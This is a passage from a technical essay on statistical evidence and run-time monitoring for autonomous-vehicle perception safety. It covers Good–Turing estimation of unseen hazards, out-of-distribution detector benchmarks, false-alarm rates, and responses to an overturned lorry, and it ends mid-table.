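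Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has made an argument of this kind since 2018. In "drive/fail/fix" development, engineers drive until something goes wrong, repair it and drive on. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that this approach could fail if surprises have a heavy tail, meaning that many rare types together make up a large share of all encounters. Common hazards turn up before rare ones, so each further million km tends to bring less improvement than the last.

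Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, apply the argument to a hypothetical developer with 10 billion miles of simulation based on 100 million miles of recorded driving, plus 10 million miles of road tests. An event that happens once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings and a 90% chance of being absent from the road tests. If there are 50 such events, about 18 will be missing from the recordings. The cars will meet one of those 18 roughly every 5.4 million miles, far more often than human drivers have fatal crashes. More simulation based on the same recordings doesn't help. Koopman and Wagner conclude that with a heavy tail, it may be too expensive to find enough unknown hazardous scenarios to be confident of safety under SOTIF, even when the car handles every known one.

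The argument assumes that each type needs its own fix, which is often too pessimistic. A car that brakes for any solid object needs no separate fixes for lorries, mattresses and lost trailers. Many surprises are also harmless, or leave time to stop and ask for help. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, calls remote assistance "the unlikely hero", but argues that companies need to take its effectiveness more seriously. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes suggests that surprises on its streets rarely end in serious injury. But none of this shows how heavy the tail is on a given set of roads.

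### Estimating the unseen mass

The unseen mass is the total probability of the kinds of situation not yet observed. It can be estimated from the number of kinds observed exactly once. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

Let pₖ be the probability that an encounter is of kind k, and suppose a fleet has recorded n independent encounters. Kind k is missing from the record with probability (1 − pₖ)ⁿ, so the expected unseen mass is:

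M = Σₖ pₖ (1 − pₖ)ⁿ

Kind k appears exactly once with probability n pₖ (1 − pₖ)ⁿ⁻¹. Let f₁ be the number of kinds seen once. Its expected value divided by n is:

E[f₁] / n = Σₖ pₖ (1 − pₖ)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums differ only by a factor of (1 − pₖ) in each term. This factor is close to 1 for rare kinds, and common kinds contribute almost nothing to either sum. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore M ≈ f₁/n. Intuitively, f₁/n is the probability that an encounter removed at random from the record is of a kind absent from the rest, since this happens only if that kind was seen once.

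The estimate distinguishes the two imaginary regions and is right for both. After a million km, a car in either region has met about 1,000 hazards. In the region with common hazards, it has met each type about 100 times and no type only once, so the estimate is zero. In the region with rare hazards, it has met about 905 types exactly once, so the estimate is 905/1,000, or about 90%.

For a more realistic example, suppose a fleet records 2,000 objects lying in its lane over a million km. Thirty kinds appear once, among them an overturned lorry, and 12 kinds appear twice. The unseen mass is about 30/2,000, or 1.5%, so an object of a new kind should appear roughly every 33,000 km. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) gives a formula for the estimate's typical error, which is about 0.4 percentage points here.

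This estimates how often something unfamiliar appears, but not how often the car then makes a dangerous error. The 30 kinds seen once provide some evidence about that error rate, because each was new when the car encountered it. If the car handled all 30 safely, the rule of three puts its failure rate on new kinds below about 10%. New kinds then cause dangerous errors in at most 0.15% of encounters, or about once every 330,000 km. That limit is far too high for a safety case. To lower it to once per 100 million km with the same unseen mass, the car would have to handle about 9,000 new kinds of object without a failure.

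The method assumes that encounters are independent draws from a stable distribution. If 12 cars from the fleet pass the same overturned lorry, the developers should count one encounter. If they count 12, the lorry is no longer a kind seen only once, and the estimate falls. As with a scenario library, the record must also contain the objects the perception system missed, which may be the most important.

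### How finer categories raise the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate depends on what counts as a kind. If the developers sort the same 2,000 objects into vehicles, debris, animals and people, each kind probably appears many times, so the estimated unseen mass is zero. If they also record orientation, colour and light, 500 combinations might appear only once, which would give an estimate of 25%. If every camera image counts as its own kind, the estimate is 100%.

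Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to kinds that have been seen, but too rarely to rely on:

Bₙ(τ) = Σₓ P(x) · 1[Nₙ(x) < τ]

Here P(x) is the probability of state x, Nₙ(x) is the number of times x occurs in n observations, and the bracket equals 1 if Nₙ(x) < τ and 0 otherwise. With τ = 1, the expression is the unseen mass. With τ = 5, it also includes the probability of every state seen one to four times.

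Pal and colleagues tested the measure on wearable motion-sensor data and hospital admissions, not on driving. They first divided a public set of 1,533 sensor recordings into 14 states by activity alone. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44 states, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The blind-spot mass rose each time, although the data stayed the same. It reached about 95% at τ = 5 both for a still finer division of their own sensor data and for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. Pal and colleagues take this agreement as evidence of a general property of machine learning in use.

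That conclusion goes too far, because the result depends heavily on the chosen division. In the public sensor data, 78 states with at most four recordings each can hold at most 20% of the 1,533 recordings. Pal and colleagues also used the observed frequency for P(x) instead of the Good–Turing formula. This gives states that never occurred a probability of zero, so the 95% consists entirely of states seen one to four times.

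The dependence on categories is still a problem for driving. Ideally, the network would behave similarly in all the situations within a category, but developers don't know where the boundaries of such categories lie. Pal and colleagues point out that merging states into broader categories can lower the blind-spot mass but never raise it. A low figure for broad categories such as "vehicle in lane" is therefore weak evidence that few surprises remain.

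### Starting from a prior belief

The rule of three uses only the driving record, not what engineers know from design reviews and tests. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the driving starts. Each mile without a failure then shifts probability towards the lower rates.

A complete prior requires a lot of detail that engineers can't justify. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The engineers might state only that they are 90% confident that the rate is at or below some target ε. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. To claim that the rate is no higher than a limit p, the worst prior puts the 90% exactly at ε and the other 10% just above p. If θ is the initial confidence, the confidence after n miles without a failure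 is at least:

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Suppose the limit p is RAND's 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε is a tenth of that. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the fleet's death rate is no higher than ε needs 76 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that it is no higher than p. That is much less than RAND's 275 million. The distance rises to 300 million miles if the initial confidence is 50%, and to 524 million if it is 10%.

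The initial confidence therefore matters a great deal, and it is hard to justify for learned perception. Basing it mainly on a scenario library means assuming that the omitted situations carry little risk, which is the premise in question. Confidence is more convincing when it is based on evidence that doesn't depend on a list of scenarios, such as a long service record of a similar car on similar roads.

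### Keeping the evidence separate for each situation

A single failure rate can also hide large differences between conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the ODD into situations such as "rainy and night" and keeps a separate count of successes and failures for each. When the situation is uncertain, it splits each outcome between the possible situations according to their probability. For example, if the probability of rain is 80%, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

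Each situation gets an expected success rate and an uncertainty. With r successes, s failures and no prior preference, they are:

expected rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Herd and colleagues tried this on an object detector and a public dataset of road images. They treated each labelled person as a trial, which the detector passed if it found the person.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected rate | Uncertainty |
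|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The overall rate of 65% obscures the 25% rate in fog at dawn or dusk. When Herd and colleagues recombined the situations, weighting each by how often it occurs, the overall rate stayed the same. Its uncertainty, however, was about 21 times that of the simple pooled count, because thousands of easy cases no longer masked the limited evidence in one situation. Using a pessimistic or an optimistic prior changed the result for clear days by less than 0.001, but moved the result for fog between 0.217 and 0.283.

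Herd and colleagues' figures suggest that the detector's success rate in fog is inadequate, although they present it as seemingly adequate but in need of more testing. If the 22 people count as independent trials, the true rate in fog is probably between 10% and 44%, clearly worse than in daylight. However, several of the people could have been in the same image, so they may not be independent.

CUBICS assumes a constant failure rate within each situation, and it counts missing a distant pedestrian the same as missing one just ahead. Dividing the ODD by dozens of conditions would also leave most situations with almost no data. Herd and colleagues say that the overall result doesn't account for situations nobody has defined. An overturned lorry on a clear morning would be grouped with ordinary lorries under "clear, dawn or dusk", and one miss would hardly change the count. CUBICS is useful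 for finding known conditions with too little evidence, but it can't estimate the unseen mass.

### Speeding up rare events in simulation

Importance sampling deals with rare events by making them common in simulation and then correcting for it. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x on the road and q(x) its probability in the simulator. Each crash gets a weight of p(x)/q(x), and the estimated crash probability over N runs is:

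P(crash) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ 1[crash in run i] · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Suppose one ordinary simulated drive in a million ends in a crash. To estimate that rate to within about 10%, developers need around 100 crashes, which takes about 100 million drives. But 10,000 drives are enough if they choose the sampling distribution q so that one drive in 100 ends in a crash and each crash has a weight of about 1/10,000.

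The weights are only as accurate as p(x), the traffic model, and small differences in how extreme behaviour is modelled can have large effects. For example, two models may agree on how hard drivers brake in 99% of cases. If one follows a normal distribution, braking five standard deviations harder than average happens about once in 3.5 million cases. If the other has a heavier tail, where the probability falls with the fourth power of the distance from the average, it happens about once in 2,100. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) proposes a heavy-tailed model of driving behaviour that fits several datasets, including highD and Waymo's, even for rare dangerous events. Simulations using this model gave crash rates consistent with real crash statistics.

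Even a very good model of how vehicles move may contain no overturned lorries and so give them a probability p(x) of zero. If an engineer adds some to the simulator by hand, any crash into one gets a weight of zero and drops out of the estimate. To weight these crashes properly, the engineer would need to know how often overturned lorries occur. Other records might provide that frequency, but nobody can provide it for an object that nobody has thought of.

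### What a software update does to the evidence

A new version of the software may fail in different places from the old one, so the old version's clean miles are not strictly evidence that the new one is safe. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks, each version drives 24 million miles. For a version with no fatal crashes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 12.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, more than ten times RAND's figure for human drivers. Koopman and Wagner think repeating full road testing for every update is probably unaffordable.

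Waymo combines the miles from all its releases, explaining that dividing them would weaken the statistics and that recent miles make up most of the total. Combining them is reasonable for judging the company's overall effect on safety, but the combined data are weaker evidence about the latest release, which Waymo evaluates separately before putting it on the road.

The methods differ in how much evidence survives an update.

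| Method | Main assumption | After an update |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Miles are independent, and the failure rate is constant | Strictly, the count starts again at zero |
| Good–Turing estimate | Encounters are independent draws from stable traffic | Still valid if the categories don't depend on the software |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | The engineers can justify their initial confidence | They must justify it again for the new version |
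| CUBICS | The failure rate is constant within each situation | Old results keep their full weight, which may make the estimate overconfident |
| Importance sampling | The traffic model has the right frequencies | Developers must repeat the simulations but can keep the traffic model |

A software update affects the Good–Turing estimate least because the estimate describes the road rather than the car. An update doesn't change how often lorries overturn or how many kinds of object the fleet has met only once. The developers do lose their evidence about how the car responds. They can recover part of it by running the new software on stored recordings, including those of the 30 objects in the earlier example that the fleet met only once. But those recordings no longer test how the software handles unfamiliar objects if the developers have since used them for training.

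## Detecting unfamiliar inputs while driving, and responding to them

A run-time monitor checks the perception system while the car drives and raises an alarm when the car should not rely on that system's output. It could protect the car in a situation that nobody listed before release. To do so, it has to raise the alarm while the car can still stop, and rarely enough that the car can respond to every alarm. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) cites an American estimate that road debris, one source of unfamiliar objects, contributed to over 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014.

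### How a detector scores an input

Most out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors compute a score s(x) for each image or pixel and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold δ. In the formulas below, a higher score means a less familiar input.

The simplest score uses the network's own confidence. For each known class k, a classifier computes a number zₖ, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

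pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), s(x) = 1 − maxₖ pₖ

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this method, known as maximum softmax probability, in 2016. One weakness is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose three classes have logits of 10, 7 and 6 for one image and 4, 1 and 0 for another. The highest probability is 94% both times, although the evidence for every class is weaker in the second image. The energy score, from 2020, keeps this information:

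s(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The first image scores −10.1 and the second −4.1, so the second counts as stranger.

The Mahalanobis distance, which researchers adapted to neural networks in 2018, uses the features that the network computes just before the logits. It measures how far they lie from the average features of the nearest known class:

s(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here e(x) is the feature vector, μ_c is the average feature vector for class c, and C is a matrix that describes how features vary within a class. A deviation adds more to the score in a direction where the training features vary little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, a deviation of 0.5 adds 25 to the score in the first and 0.25 in the second.

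An ensemble consists of several networks that developers train separately, and its score measures how much they disagree:

s(x) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

M is the number of networks, pₘ the probabilities from network m, and p̄ their average. H is the entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. If two networks both give 50% to "car" and 50% to "lorry", the score is zero, because both outputs indicate the same ambiguity in the image. If one gives 100% to "car" and the other gives 100% to "lorry", the average is the same, but the score is the maximum possible for two networks.

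Reconstruction methods use a second network that has learned to redraw ordinary road scenes. The score is the difference between the image x and the redrawn version x̂:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

The redrawing network should reproduce asphalt well and a sofa badly, so the sofa stands out.

All five scores can miss the overturned lorry if the classifier mistakes its pale roof for sky. The classifier's confidence may then be high, its logits large and its features close to the average for sky. The other networks in an ensemble may make the same mistake because they were trained on the same images, and the redrawn image may show sky too.

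Developers can also train the network on stand-ins for unfamiliar objects, for example by pasting animals or furniture into road scenes. They add a loss term that is lower when the network spreads its probability evenly over all classes for these objects. This method, called outlier exposure, raises the scores of objects that resemble the stand-ins.

### Results on road-obstacle benchmarks

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark that researchers still use to compare detectors on road scenes. One part has 100 images with unknown objects anywhere in the scene. The other has 327 images with obstacles on the road, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Detectors give every pixel a score, and the organisers keep the correct answers private.

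A common measure is the false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95. The evaluators first find the threshold δ at which the detector flags 95% of the pixels that belong to unfamiliar objects. FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels that it also flags at that threshold:

FPR95 = P(s ≥ δ | ordinary), with δ chosen so that P(s ≥ δ | unfamiliar) = 0.95

Some researchers use the same name for the reverse measure. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then measure the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts. In their photograph tests, this share averaged over 60% for confidence-based scores, so detectors using these scores missed most of the unfamiliar images.

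The table gives FPR95 in the first sense. Its 2026 entries come from *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) and *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Year of result | Unknown objects anywhere | Obstacles on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 2021 | 91.1% | 77.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2021 | 87.0% | 13.1% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 2021 | 72.0% | 16.6% |
| Reconstruction (image resynthesis) | 2021 | 25.9% | 4.7% |
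| Outlier exposure (maximised entropy) | 2021 | 15.0% | 0.8% |
| Energy-based (PEBAL) | 2022 | 40.8% | 12.7% |
| UNO | 2024 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| LARAD | 2026 | 2.5% | 0.07% |
| SAFe | 2026 | 4.1% | 0.04% |

SAFe uses features from DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision network trained on unlabelled images. It estimates how probable each feature vector would be in ordinary road scenes and flags the improbable ones. It then uses SAM3, a network that outlines objects, to combine the scores of neighbouring pixels.

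LARAD is meant to detect familiar objects in the wrong place, such as a bin in the driving lane. Mu and colleagues argue that most detectors overlook these objects because they respond to unusual textures. They made over 6,000 training images by moving such objects from the background onto the road. This approach seems promising for the lorry, whose parts are familiar but whose position is not. LARAD did worse on another dataset with many very small obstacles, which Mu and colleagues attribute to its reliance on the layout of the scene.

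These are large improvements in five years, but a method with a low false-positive rate per pixel can still raise many false alarms. In 2021 the outlier-exposure method had an FPR95 of only 0.8% on road obstacles. Chan and colleagues also counted its errors by connected region, using the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms and counting an obstacle as found if the overlap exceeded 25%. The method missed 136 of 388 obstacles and marked 151 false regions, almost one for every two images. SAFe's rate is twenty times lower, at 0.04%, but that is still about 300 road pixels in a two-megapixel image. Those pixels are easy to ignore if they are scattered, but the car may brake if they form a patch.

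The scores also depend on how closely the test images resemble the training images. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues) contains scenes from cluttered Indian roads, with obstacles such as tyres, animals and piles of stones. One of its test sets resembles its training images, while another consists of video from a cheap dashboard camera. Delić and colleagues report that UNO, trained on the Indian images, had an FPR95 for road obstacles of 1.2% on the first test set and 92.3% on the dashboard video. SAFe's rate rose only from 1.5% to 4.4%, though it was 19% for unknown objects anywhere in the dashboard video.

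Detectors for lidar are much less advanced. Nekrasov and colleagues placed objects on roads in front of a car with a 128-beam lidar and tested five simple methods. The best, an ensemble, had an FPR95 of 58%. In one case the network labelled a chair on the road "other-vehicle" with high certainty. They evaluated the methods only on points within 50 metres, but a car travelling at 110 km/h needs 65 metres to stop.

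SAFe takes 7.7 seconds to process one image on a professional graphics card. A car at 110 km/h travels 235 metres in that time, almost twice its 120-metre distance from the lorry in the running example. Delić and colleagues say that refining the masks takes three quarters of the time, so a faster version may be possible. LARAD avoids this step by using a single network.

### False alarms when real events are rare

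Suppose a car moves at 10 metres per second and its monitor checks 10 frames a second, or one frame per metre. If the car meets one dangerous unfamiliar object every 10,000 km, the monitor checks 10 million frames for each such event. A false-alarm rate of 1% per frame then gives 100,000 false alarms per real event. Even if the real object sets off the alarm in 100 frames, only about one alarm in a thousand is genuine. Reducing this to one false alarm per event would require a rate of one in 10 million frames.

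Engineers can reduce the number of false alarms by requiring an alarm in several successive frames. How well this works depends on whether false alarms in neighbouring frames are independent. The table compares independent false alarms with ones that have a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, both at an overall rate of 1%.

| Successive frames required | Extra wait | False alarms per event, independent | False alarms per event, persistent |
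|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | About 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 10 | 8,100 |
| 10 | 0.9 s | Practically none | 3,900 |

The persistent case is more realistic because an odd shadow or a patch of fresh asphalt is still there a tenth of a second later. In that case, waiting almost a second removes only about 60% of the false alarms.

A better filter also uses movement. A real obstacle stays at one place on the road while the car approaches, whereas dirt on the lens moves with the car. The monitor can track each alarm's position on the road and discard alarms whose position changes. A drawing on the road also stays in one place, so the monitor needs depth measurements to rule it out. Filtering can't recover a lorry that the detector misses in every frame. Delić and colleagues scored each image separately and left consistency over time to future work.

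### Is the problem solvable in general?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that no algorithm can learn OOD detection in every setting. A detector has to work for many possible kinds of unfamiliar input, but it trains only on familiar ones. For example, suppose two regions have identical training images, including many that show pale road signs against a pale sky. On the road, half of the scenes that look like this contain an overturned lorry in the first region, and none do in the second. The best detector would raise an alarm for these scenes in the first region and stay silent in the second, but the detector cannot tell from the training data which region the car is in.

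This example relies on familiar and unfamiliar inputs looking alike. Fang and colleagues show that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when the two never overlap. In that case, standard fully connected networks can learn to do it only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are too many possible images for this to help in practice. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should design different detectors for different settings rather than expect one to work everywhere.

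Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs isn't enough, even with unlimited data. But if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one, a detector can accept inputs within τ of a training example and reject the rest. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. They suggest that practical detectors do well because real data has helpful properties of this kind.

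This is a good reply to the claim that OOD detection is hopeless, but for a safety case, the developers would have to show that unfamiliar objects on their roads are at least τ away from familiar ones in the chosen features. The pale roof, for example, may be very close to sky in those features.

Li and colleagues object to the methods themselves, because neither softmax confidence nor feature distance measures whether an input comes from a new distribution. Low softmax confidence means the network is unsure which known class the input belongs to, and a large feature distance means the input's features are unusual. A familiar photograph that contains both a desk and a chair can make a classifier unsure, and Li and colleagues found that such photographs were hard to separate from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

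Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies. An ensemble's disagreement tends to shrink as its networks are trained on more familiar data, even though unfamiliar objects are no less common in the world. Outlier exposure lowered a small classifier's accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects with an altered appearance. Adding a class called "anything else" worked only for objects that resembled the training examples of that class. To find the limit of feature-based methods, they trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector cannot be trained this way. Even with the largest network they tried, the classifier's AUROC was over 5 percentage points short of perfect.

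Newer detectors rely less on features learned for a fixed list of classes. Delić and colleagues compared two versions of the same network architecture, one trained on labelled photographs and the other with DINOv3's label-free method. Averaged over their validation sets, FPR95 was 17.7% with labelled training and 7.8% with DINOv3's method. Li and colleagues agree that broad pre-training helps but say it does not remove the mismatch.

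An easier task is to detect anything on the road that the car cannot drive over, whether or not it belongs to a known class, as the obstacle part of Chan and colleagues' benchmark requires. The detector can then work mainly by recognising drivable road, which is well represented in the training data.

A network can also perceive an unfamiliar input correctly, as Guérin and colleagues' brightened photographs showed. A monitor might flag a van with unusual paintwork that the network detected correctly, yet fail to flag an ordinary pedestrian at dusk whom the network missed. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) therefore judge monitors by the network's mistakes they catch. They still want developers to test monitors on each type of unfamiliar input, since a monitor may catch mistakes in fog but not those involving new objects.

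### Refusing to answer, and giving several answers

In selective prediction, the system uses the network's output only when the score is at or below the threshold, and otherwise withholds it. The error rate among accepted outputs is:

R(δ) = P(error and s ≤ δ) / P(s ≤ δ)

Suppose a network errs on 200 of 10,000 frames. If the system rejects the 500 frames with the highest scores and they contain 120 of the errors, the error rate on the rest is 80 in 9,500, or 0.84%. Researchers call the accepted share "coverage", which is different from the coverage of a scenario library. Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, uses the trade-off between error rate and accepted share to connect the network with safety requirements. A safety engineer can set the permissible error rate and find how many frames the system would have to reject.

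Rejecting an input works well when someone else can handle it, as when a hospital passes a rejected scan to a doctor. In a robotaxi at 110 km/h, the planner still has to control the car during rejected frames, so the low error rate on accepted frames applies to only part of the drive.

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. The developers take n labelled calibration examples that the network did not train on. For each, they compute how badly the right label fits, for instance 1 minus the probability the network gave it. To allow an error rate of α, they choose q, the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these values. For a new input, the set contains every label that fits at least that well:

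C(x) = {y : 1 − p_y(x) ≤ q}, with P(right label in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

With 999 calibration examples and α = 1%, q is the 990th smallest value. The new example's value is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks in the combined list, so it exceeds q at most 1% of the time. The guarantee holds even for a poor network, which produces larger sets such as {car, lorry, road sign}.

The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. An overturned lorry breaks this assumption if the calibration images come from a process that never produces one. Frames from one recording cause a similar problem, because they resemble each other more than they resemble a frame from tomorrow's drive. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a network can satisfy it and still fail on every overturned lorry. A prediction set also can't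 contain the right label if that label isn't among the classes.

Developers can also use the method to set a monitor's threshold. They choose δ so that at most 1% of familiar calibration frames raise an alarm, and the same limit is guaranteed for new familiar frames if they are exchangeable with the calibration frames. In the example above, a 1% rate led to 100,000 false alarms per event. Guaranteeing a rate of one in 10 million would require about 10 million calibration frames. Neither guarantee applies to how many unfamiliar objects the monitor detects.

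### Sensing obstacles without recognising them

Some protections don't depend on knowing what an object is. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot that compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser scanner detects. For a car, the rule could be to brake if:

d ≤ v·t + v²/(2a) + m

Here d is the distance to the nearest solid surface in the car's path, v the speed, t the reaction time, a the deceleration and m a margin. At 110 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second, a braking distance of 65 metres and a 2-metre margin, the car must start to respond when the surface is about 82 metres away.

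This rule works well for large obstacles. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.1 degrees apart vertically, a lorry roof 7 metres wide and 2.5 metres high reflects about 200 beams at 120 metres. At the same distance, a strip of tyre 60 centimetres wide and 10 centimetres high reflects one or none. Software also has to separate objects from the road surface, and Nekrasov and colleagues note that common methods for this give noisy results and miss many small objects.

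Ferreira and colleagues warn that rules based on raw sensor data can be too conservative or even impossible to use. Spray and exhaust fumes on a road reflect laser light, as solid objects do. A car that braked for every reflection would stop constantly, but if it ignored weak reflections, it might miss a dark object. Learned filters can separate spray from solid objects, but they too can fail on unfamiliar inputs.

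Different sensors help if they fail in different situations. Suppose the camera system misses 1% of obstacles and the lidar misses 0.1%. If the misses are independent, both miss one obstacle in 100,000. If half of the lidar's misses happen in dense fog that also blinds the camera, both miss at least one in 2,000, or at least 50 times as many. Two networks trained on the same list of objects can share a weakness even when their sensors are different.

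Designers also have to decide what happens when two sensors disagree. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car misses fewer obstacles but responds to both sensors' false alarms. If both must detect an obstacle before the car brakes, false alarms fall, but the car won't brake for one that the weaker sensor misses. One compromise is to slow down when one sensor reports an obstacle and brake hard only when the second confirms it.

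Ferreira and colleagues classify an overturned truck as a "semantic shift", meaning a known kind of object in an unusual state, and write that backup sensors cannot deal with this type of threat. That is true if the backup has to recognise the truck, but a lidar that only measures whether the lane is free does not need to recognise it.

Cross-checks compare sources that should agree and flag contradictions. The car can compare its occupancy grid with the detector's list of boxes and treat any solid region without a box as an unknown obstacle. It can also check its camera images against a map, or watch whether several vehicles ahead swerve around the same place. These checks raise false alarms when a map is out of date or a driver swerves for no reason.

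### Responding to an alarm

In the development process that Hodge and colleagues describe, developers decide in advance what the car does immediately after an alert, how they will assess the alert's impact, and how they will correct the underlying problem. The right immediate response depends on what the monitor has detected. If fog or dirt has degraded a sensor, cleaning it or relying on another may restore good perception. For a new kind of object, Ferreira and colleagues advise against relying on a better estimate to recover. The car should treat the object as solid without waiting for the right label.

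The mildest response is to slow down. Suppose fog limits the sensors' range to 30 metres, and the car takes half a second to react and can brake at 4 metres per second squared on the wet road. It can then stop within that range only if it is travelling at 49 km/h or less. Slowing down also gives the sensors more time to observe an object before the car reaches it, and a needless slowdown is usually less dangerous than needless hard braking.

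How strongly the car responds has to depend on how reliable the alarm is. In the earlier illustration, one in 100 cases of needless braking ended in a rear-end crash. If the car braked hard for each of the 3,900 persistent false alarms in the table, it would cause 39 rear-end crashes for every real unfamiliar object. That would be unacceptable, so a monitor with this false-alarm rate can at most trigger a mild response or a second check.

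If the car can't safely continue, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it must find a place to stop on its own, perhaps using the same perception system that caused the alarm.

Stopping can be dangerous too. A car that stops just beyond a bend, in a tunnel or on a railway crossing may be in more danger than one that carries on slowly. It might block an ambulance, or stop beside a burning vehicle it failed to identify. Ideally the car continues to a hard shoulder or side street, but it needs enough working sensors to get there. A design that always stops immediately when the monitor raises an alarm is simpler to analyse, but doesn't account for these dangers.

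Once the car has slowed or stopped, it can ask a remote operator for help. Typically, the operator looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a path, while the car still controls its own steering and brakes. Remote help suits decisions that take time, such as whether to drive around a lorry on the hard shoulder. It is too slow for the first response, because a car at 110 km/h covers over 300 metres in 10 seconds.

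False alarms also use up operators' time. With 3,900 of them per 10,000 km, a car moving at 10 metres per second would call an operator about every four minutes. If each call took 30 seconds, a fleet of 1,000 cars would keep about 120 operators busy with false alarms alone. Operators who see almost nothing but false alarms may also become less attentive. The car has to be safe while it waits for an operator, and it needs a fallback for when it loses its connection.

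### Assuring the monitor

A safety case that relies on a monitor needs evidence about the monitor as well. Extending the earlier formula for unfamiliar inputs U, the rate of dangerous errors that remain is:

P(U) · P(error | U) · P(no timely alarm | error, U)

In the earlier example, the first two factors gave a rate of 0.04%. If the monitor catches 95% of these errors in time, the rate falls to 0.002%. If it catches half, the rate falls to 0.02%. Developers cannot determine which of these applies from a benchmark score based on 95% of unfamiliar pixels. The last factor concerns the inputs on which the perception network fails, and a monitor that uses the same features may fail on them too.

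Ferreira and colleagues regard simplicity as a key property of safety monitors because engineers can make simple monitors highly reliable. The braking rule above is simple, and engineers can check most of it by ordinary methods. SAFe adds 258 million trainable parameters to the large networks it builds on, so it is about as hard to assure as the perception network. According to Henriksson, ISO 26262 lists 75 techniques for reducing risk in software, and for a component at ASIL D, about two thirds are unsuitable for machine learning or need adaptation.

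Testing a monitor for unfamiliar inputs requires objects that its developers did not use in training, and each object is new only the first time it is used. Chan and colleagues' obstacle dataset has 31 kinds of object, so by the rule of three, even a perfect result would only put the failure rate on new kinds below about 10%. That bound also assumes the kinds are a random sample of what cars encounter, but researchers picked them. Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark cannot certify that a system is fit for use on the road.

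Developers should test the monitor again with every new version of the network, because Henriksson found that the performance of OOD detectors varied with the network's stage of training. Developers also have to recheck the threshold. A benchmark's evaluators can set it using the labelled unfamiliar objects, but developers have no such labels for objects the car has not yet encountered. A new camera can also shift all the scores, as UNO's results on the Indian roads suggest.

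### The lorry, from first frame to standstill

The car is travelling at 110 km/h when the overturned lorry comes into view 120 metres ahead. The detector misclassifies the roof as sky and outputs no box. The softmax-based anomaly score stays low because the network is confident. A detector like SAFe might detect that the features are unusual for sky, if it were fast enough to run in the car. But SAFe also uses SAM3 to outline the road, pavement, ground, vegetation and sky, and sets the anomaly score in those areas to the minimum. If SAM3 also labels the roof as sky, this step removes the high score that would have flagged the lorry.

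The lidar measures a solid surface across the lane, so the occupancy grid marks that space as occupied, but the detector lists no object there. The monitor treats this contradiction as an unknown obstacle. The car must brake harder the more frames the monitor waits for. The figures in the table are for brakes that take another 0.3 seconds to act and a car that should stop 2 metres short of the obstacle.

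| Successive frames required | Distance left when braking starts | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 m | 4.3 m/s² |
| 3 | 105 m | 4.5 m/s² |
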